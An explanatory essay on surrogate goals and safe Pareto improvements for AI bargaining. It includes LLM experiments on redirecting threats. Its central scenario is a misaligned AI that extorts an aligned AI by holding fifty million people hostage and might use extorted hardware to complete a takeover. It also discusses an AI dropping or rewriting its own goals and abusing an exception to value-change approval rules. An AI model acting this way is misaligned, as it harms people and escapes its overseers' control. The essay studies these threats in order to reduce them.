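Even then, other agents may not believe that the AI has the surrogate goal. Baumann notes in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that observers often judge what an agent values by what it does. An aligned AI that evacuates cities before floods shows that it cares about people. It could show that it cares about preventing money from being burnt by spending a fortune on fireproof vaults, but a good surrogate goal shouldn't waste the AI's resources. Baumann hopes that designers can avoid this conflict by making an AI's goals visible to everyone.

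To keep the surrogate goal from interfering with ordinary work, the AI could care about burnt money only when someone burns it to carry out a threat, and not when a bank catches fire by accident. This requires the AI to recognize threats reliably, which is hard, as the earlier puzzles about baselines showed.

A misaligned AI might also threaten the original goal and the surrogate goal at once. If designers gave their AI the surrogate goal of preventing grain from being burned, one fire could both starve the hostages and attack the surrogate goal, so the two goals should be unrelated. Baumann also suggests a surrogate goal whose violation can get worse without limit. A misaligned AI could then make a bigger threat by threatening to burn more money instead of threatening more people.

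In the boldest version of the idea, carrying out a failed threat would leave the captives better off. The target's AI might be averse to the misaligned AI giving its captives better food and medicine, but only when it did so to carry out a threat. Baumann thinks this version is particularly brittle. If the target's AI misjudged what counted as a threat, it might start trying to stop people from being fed.

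### Would the AI keep the goal?

Yudkowsky (2017) had considered a similar idea and rejected it. In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, he argues that designers should keep an AI's design far from any design that would bring about something worse than quickly killing everyone. One of his examples is an AI that contains an exact representation of what humans value. If an error reversed the sign of its goal, the AI might pursue whatever humans would hate most.

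One possible patch is to make the AI rank something meaningless, such as a particular arrangement of boxes on a table, as even worse than universal torture. If its goal were reversed, the AI would then arrange boxes instead of torturing people. According to Baumann, Yudkowsky thought the patch would fail because the AI would not want to keep it. An AI with a surrogate goal of preventing money from being burnt has the same reason to protect money as its designers had to protect people. It could adopt a second surrogate goal to draw threats away from the first, or delete the first so that nobody could threaten it.

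Deleting the surrogate goal would put people back in danger. Adding another surrogate goal might not, because a threat to make platinum spheres is as harmless to people as a threat to burn money. But the misaligned AI would have to keep track of each change and believe it was real, and it might decide that threatening people was simpler.

Baumann doesn't think the problem is insurmountable. The AI could value keeping its modified goals, although he isn't sure how to build this in without also blocking useful changes. An updateless AI might not need new goals, because it can treat burnt money as a disaster whenever someone threatens to burn it, if that is the best policy.

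He also mentions Stuart Armstrong's suggestion for an AI that does no harm even if its goal is reversed. Designers pick two excellent outcomes, score one as 1 and the other as −1, and score everything else as 0. The worst outcome anyone could threaten this AI with would then be an excellent one. However, an AI with only this goal would be indifferent between fifty million people starving and the same people living normally, unless one of these made its preferred outcome more likely.

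### Safe Pareto improvements

A surrogate goal is one kind of safe Pareto improvement, which is a change to how delegates play a game that leaves every party at least as well off, however the delegates would otherwise have played. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, introduce the concept with a story about two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want an oil-rich desert. Each sends a commission to decide whether to demand the desert or give way. By default the commissions bring armies, so if both demand the desert, they go to war.

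| | Bobbesia demands | Bobbesia gives way |
|---|---|---|
| Aliceland demands | with armies: −3, −3; without armies: 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Aliceland gives way | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The two parliaments can instead tell their commissions to leave the armies at home and to treat a clash between unarmed leaders as if it were a war worth −3 to each side. The commissions then face the same choices and rewards as before, so they should make the same decisions. But if both demand the desert, each country actually gets 1 instead of −3. Neither parliament has to predict how likely a clash is or agree with the other about who deserves the oil.

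Each country has to make its instruction conditional on the other giving the same one, because an armed country could invade an unarmed one. Oesterheld and Conitzer also assume that delegates never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. In some games, only one side has to change its delegate's instructions. This is closer to a surrogate goal, since an aligned AI's designers can hardly count on a misaligned AI to change its own goals.

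A surrogate goal may improve on the default but still be less attractive than some third option. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* discusses this problem, which Oesterheld calls a gap in the justification for surrogate goals. In the hostage example, the target would do even better if it could commit to refusing every demand and the AI backed down. If both sides hold out for a better outcome of this kind, they may never agree to the harmless version of the conflict.

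DiGiovanni and colleagues narrow the gap for AIs that can read each other's code. In their scheme, each side submits a program that first works out what would happen if both sides followed their original plans. If the result would be a damaging clash and both programs propose the same better outcome, the programs switch to it. Otherwise each follows its original plan. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that a side loses nothing in expectation by submitting such a program instead of its original one, if it is sure that nobody will punish it for being willing to renegotiate.

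The two sides might still disagree about which better outcome to switch to, so each side's program can offer a set of acceptable outcomes that depends on what the other program offers. Under somewhat stronger assumptions, each side then gets at least as much as in its least favourite efficient outcome, where "efficient" means that neither side could do better without hurting the other.

In the game of chicken from the discussion of commitment races, the AI binds itself to starve the hostages unless it gets 20, and the target binds itself to refuse. Among the efficient outcomes, the worst for the target is paying 20 and the worst for the AI is getting nothing. The two sides could agree, through their programs, that if these commitments clash, the target destroys 20 units of its own hardware and the AI lets the hostages live. Neither side does better than it would have by giving in, so neither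 has a reason to make tougher demands in the hope of reaching this outcome.

These results assume that the players choose their programs without seeing or influencing each other's choices, and that they can check exactly how the other program would have responded to a different program. DiGiovanni adds that one of the algorithms needs repair because it makes its fallback offer unconditionally, which leaves it open to exploitation. He wants to know whether surrogate goals could work without such precise checks, since a threatener might only need to verify that the target's AI has the surrogate goal and is free to act on it.

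### Would both sides bargain as before?

A forum critic objects that people have a reason to take a conflict less seriously if they know it will be harmless. In the hostage game of chicken, a target may drop its vow to refuse because it risks losing 100. But if a clash only burns the AI's money, the target's designers lose nothing, so they would always want their AI to refuse. A misaligned AI that expected this would see no point in burning money and would go back to threatening people.

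Oesterheld replied that he knew of this requirement and thought people could sometimes meet it. An agent that changes its own goals immediately will make all its later decisions with the new ones. Or two rivals could each hire a lawyer and agree to pay the lawyers as if the harmless conflict were real. Each lawyer would then earn less by losing, even if they knew the client didn't mind. He granted that a client might respond by hiring a more aggressive lawyer. He also accepted that it would be a problem if someone planning to hand their affairs to an AI in twenty years made different decisions in the meantime because of the AI's surrogate goal.

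This objection seems serious to me for AI developers, because they keep retraining the same AI rather than choosing a lawyer once, and each round of training would be a chance to make it slightly tougher. DiGiovanni suggests that the other side might agree to a harmless conflict only if the target's demands were the same as they would have been otherwise. It is an open question whether the target must only avoid raising its demands when the other side agrees, or must also demand no more than it would have if it had known from the start that the other side would refuse.

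The two sides might avoid this problem by doing without delegates that have different goals. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) studies players who write their moves on paper and commit to act on the result. The players will treat this "token game" like the real one only if its payoffs are a rescaled copy of the real payoffs. In one version of chicken, each player gets −9 from a crash, 1 from losing and 5 from winning. With the help of payments between the players, the token game moves every payoff halfway towards 5, so a crash is worth −2, losing is worth 3 and winning is still worth 5. A crash is now less bad, but the players' choices compare with one another just as they did before.

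This doesn't work for the hostage game, at least without outside help. If the AI gives up and frees everyone, or the target pays the ransom, neither side can do better without making the other do worse. The token game would have to keep the payoffs for both outcomes the same, and any rescaling that does so also leaves all the other payoffs unchanged, including those for the clash. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that a two-player game with several such outcomes has no improvement of this kind, even if the players can also commit to destroying their own resources. To make only the clash milder, the target needs an AI that actually wants to avoid money being burnt.

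In theory, outside help would make a big difference. Sauerberg and Oesterheld find that if a third party will buy a contract that pays out according to the result of the token game, an improvement exists in almost any game where the players' interests aren't completely opposed. After a partial takeover, though, the two sides might struggle to find someone they both trusted who could afford the bet.

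### Experiments with language models

A surrogate goal works only if the target's AI responds to a threat to burn money just as it would have responded to the real threat. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, which Oesterheld and four co-authors published in April 2026, reports what they believe are the first experiments on this.

The researchers prepared 101 scenarios with help from GPT-4. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner pay for a listing in its directory. In the ordinary version, the company threatens to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn as much of its own money as it would have spent on the rumours. Each scenario also has a version with a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas. The researchers asked each model about each threat 20 times,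 and compared how often the model gave in to surrogate threats with how often it had originally given in to ordinary ones.

The researchers tried three main approaches. The simplest was a prompt that explained surrogate goals and asked the model to adopt one. The second was fine-tuning, or further training on examples, to make the model answer surrogate threats as it had answered ordinary ones. The third was scaffolding, which is code that calls the model several times. The model decided in one conversation whether a scenario contained a surrogate threat, translated that threat into an ordinary one in another, and responded to the translation in a fresh conversation. In a variant, the researchers also fine-tuned the model to translate. The fresh conversation contained nothing about surrogate goals, so the model couldn't refuse more readily on the grounds that nobody would be hurt.

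Fine-tuning matched the models' ordinary responses best, and scaffolding was a close second. The prompt did much worse, and it also changed how models responded to ordinary threats, which the other methods hardly did.

Scaffolding had the fewest side effects. The researchers wrote another 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was making a surrogate threat. Some used deliberately confusing wording, such as a bush fire "threatening" a house full of cash. With scaffolding, models changed their behaviour in these scenarios by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points at most. The change was about 9 points for fine-tuned models. For models given only the prompt, it was a little over 5 points if they could reason before answering and more than 10 if they could not. The prompt also lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores on standard tests of ability, apparently because the model refused more questions,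 while GPT-4's scores held up.

The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, all of which were old by 2026. The researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, in April 2024. Newer models might well follow the prompt better, so I put more weight on the idea of separating the steps than on the ranking of the methods. GPT-3.5 also refused to translate so many threats during scaffolding that only 55 of the 101 scenarios produced usable results.

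The behaviour the methods had to copy was partly artificial. In early trials some models never gave in to threats, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. So the researchers added instructions that told the models to ignore pointless threats and made their responses more varied.

The models also had only two options, to give in or refuse. A real target might attempt a rescue, smuggle in food or make a counter-offer, and it is unclear what the equivalent of a rescue would be if the misaligned AI were threatening to burn its own money instead. The paper describes a similar problem for a business that could respond to hostile advertising with its own advertisements.

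Most importantly for the hostage scenario, nobody in these experiments had to choose whom or what to threaten. The experiments show that developers could get a model to treat burnt money much like real harm, but not that a misaligned AI would threaten to burn money instead of harming humans. The misaligned AI would also have to believe that the target would keep the scaffolding, which is easier to remove than a learned goal.

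### Would a misaligned AI switch to the harmless threat?

If the target minds both threats equally and the AI would lose the same amount from either, the AI has no reason to prefer the harmless one. The designers of the April 2026 experiments acknowledge this and suggest that the target could also become less willing to give in to threats against people. But a misaligned AI that hadn't noticed the surrogate goal would then meet more refusals, and might harm more people.

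DiGiovanni describes a gentler approach, in which the AI loses slightly less by carrying out the harmless threat than by harming the hostages. In the original example, the AI loses 5 by harming the hostages. The target could be just as willing to give in when the AI threatens to burn 4.9 units of its own resources. The AI's chance of getting the ransom stays the same, and it loses slightly less if it has to follow through. If the AI doubts that the target would be as willing to give in to the harmless threat, the target can accept a threat to burn even less.

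How big a discount does the target need? It can't be sure, because the AI may know things that it doesn't, such as how other agents would react if the AI killed people. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, models this problem. Let θₒ be the AI's payoff from carrying out a threat against people, and θₛ its payoff from carrying out one against the surrogate goal. Only the AI knows these numbers, and it threatens the surrogate goal if θₛ is larger. If p is the chance that it carries out a threat and T is the harm to people, the surrogate goal saves the target an expected

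p × T × P(θₛ > θₒ)

But a threat that is cheaper to carry out also puts the AI in a stronger bargaining position. If the two sides split the gains from a deal according to the Nash bargaining solution, the target's expected loss from this is

α × E[max(θₛ − θₒ, 0)] / 2

where α is how credible the threat is. Baumann lets both payoffs vary around their averages in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The table applies his formulas to the hostage example, with pT = 24 and α = 0.3.

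| Average discount on the harmless threat | Share of threats redirected | Harm avoided | Bargaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 12.0 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 76% | 18.2 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 92% | 22.1 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 98% | 23.6 | 0.45 |

Baumann concludes that a target can't redirect nearly all threats without weakening its bargaining position, and that a surrogate goal might sometimes not be worthwhile. He says the benefit could still outweigh the loss if carrying out the threat would be terrible, and in the hostage example it clearly does. However, the discount has a limit. If harming the hostages would lose the AI 5, the target can't offer a discount of more than 5 unless the AI profits from burning money. If the AI's private information could easily make a difference of 10 either way, a discount of 5 would leave many threats aimed at people.

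A misaligned AI may also be unsure how much its victim minds burnt money, because that surrogate goal is new, whereas it knows from long experience that humans and their allies care about human lives. *Surrogate goals under uncertainty* (Baumann, 2019) shows that a cautious threatener may then threaten the familiar goal even if the new one looks more vulnerable on average. In one example, the threatener has a lot to lose if the victim turns out to be almost invulnerable, but gains little extra if the victim is very vulnerable.

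Suppose this AI knows exactly how vulnerable the target is to threats against people, but its estimate of the target's vulnerability to threats to burn money follows a log-normal distribution, the skewed curve that results from multiplying many uncertain factors. If the logarithm of that estimate has a standard deviation of 1, the target has to look about 2.7 times as vulnerable, on average, to threats to burn money as to threats against people before the AI will switch. If the standard deviation is 2, the ratio has to be about 55. A target could reduce this uncertainty by letting misaligned AIs test its reactions, but that would also help them plan their extortion.

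### Would there be more threats?

Threatening to burn money is easier than taking hostages, because the AI spends nothing on holding them. If everything else in the original example stays the same, the AI gains from threats once about 7 per cent of targets give in, instead of about 12 per cent.

More agents could also threaten a surrogate goal. Few AIs will ever control fifty million people, but any AI with spare resources could try to exploit one, as could a human criminal or a prankster. If the target received seven times as many threats and gave in to one in five, its expected loss would be back at 28. That would still be much better for people, because the target would lose hardware instead of lives. But misaligned AIs would collect that hardware and might use it to complete their takeover.

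The target could keep threats rare by making surrogate threats as demanding to carry out as threats against humans. It might mind burnt money only if the threatener had first locked away as many resources as it would need to hold hostages, and could prove that it was able to take them. This follows from Baumann's requirement that the change neither help nor hurt the threatener, although he doesn't discuss this condition. A misaligned AI would then gain little from the surrogate goal except the small discount.

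### When the AI already holds people

The surrogate goal has to be in place before the misaligned AI makes its threat, and preferably before it captures anyone. An AI that has built a machine to starve its hostages unless the ransom arrives can't switch to burning money if the target adopts the surrogate goal a week later. Even without such a machine, the AI might see the change of goals as an attempt to make its hostages worthless, and harm some of them to discourage other targets from trying the same.

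DiGiovanni suggests that an aligned AI may also have to adopt a surrogate goal before making any other commitments about bargaining. If it first commits to refusing all demands and then adopts the goal, it may have made that commitment knowing that it would never face the consequences. If it adopts the goal first, it will already dread burnt money when it decides how tough to be.

Developers could accidentally prevent an AI from adopting a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni gives the example of a seemingly sensible precaution against misalignment, a rule that forbids an AI from changing its values without human approval. If a war had killed everyone who could approve the change, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. In the hostage scenario, those people might be among the captives. He suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't reach any humans. However, a misaligned AI might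 abuse the exception, and it would come too late if the AI had already received a threat.

An AI that already holds people may also lose less by harming them than by carrying out a threat against the surrogate goal. It has already used the resources to capture them, and harming them may lose it much less than 5, particularly if it wants their land or no longer wants to feed them. If it would lose only 0.5 by starving them, the target has to treat a threat to burn less than 0.5 as equally serious, which would make the target easy for everyone else to extort. If the AI would gain by starving them, it is asking for something in return for keeping them alive, and no surrogate goal will help.

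Captives also give a threatener leverage over several targets at once. Threatening fifty million hostages puts pressure on the aligned AI, the hostages' governments and everyone with relatives in the region, whereas threatening to burn money puts pressure only on an agent with the surrogate goal. Baumann describes a similar problem with Alice's family, who don't want her to die either. If her relatives choose different surrogate goals, a death threat is still the only way to threaten them all together. He suggests that agents with similar goals adopt similar surrogates, but he doesn't know how they would coordinate this.

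Governments would find it especially hard to adopt a surrogate goal. Baumann notes that some people react to the burning of flags or holy books almost as if these were surrogate goals, but a government can't decide overnight to feel that way about banknotes. It could let an AI with a surrogate goal negotiate for it, but a president who gave away data centres to stop somebody from burning their own money would have trouble explaining this to voters, and a misaligned AI could predict that.

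A surrogate goal also doesn't protect people the AI uses as shields or injures to tie up the target's doctors. These tactics depend on people being in the way or needing treatment, so the AI can't get the same effect by burning money.

If a surrogate goal deflected every threat, a misaligned AI would no longer need hostages for extortion. It would have no reason to torment anyone, but it would also lose one of its few reasons to keep people alive. The aligned AI would have to give it another reason to do so, perhaps by compensating it for building its factories somewhere else.
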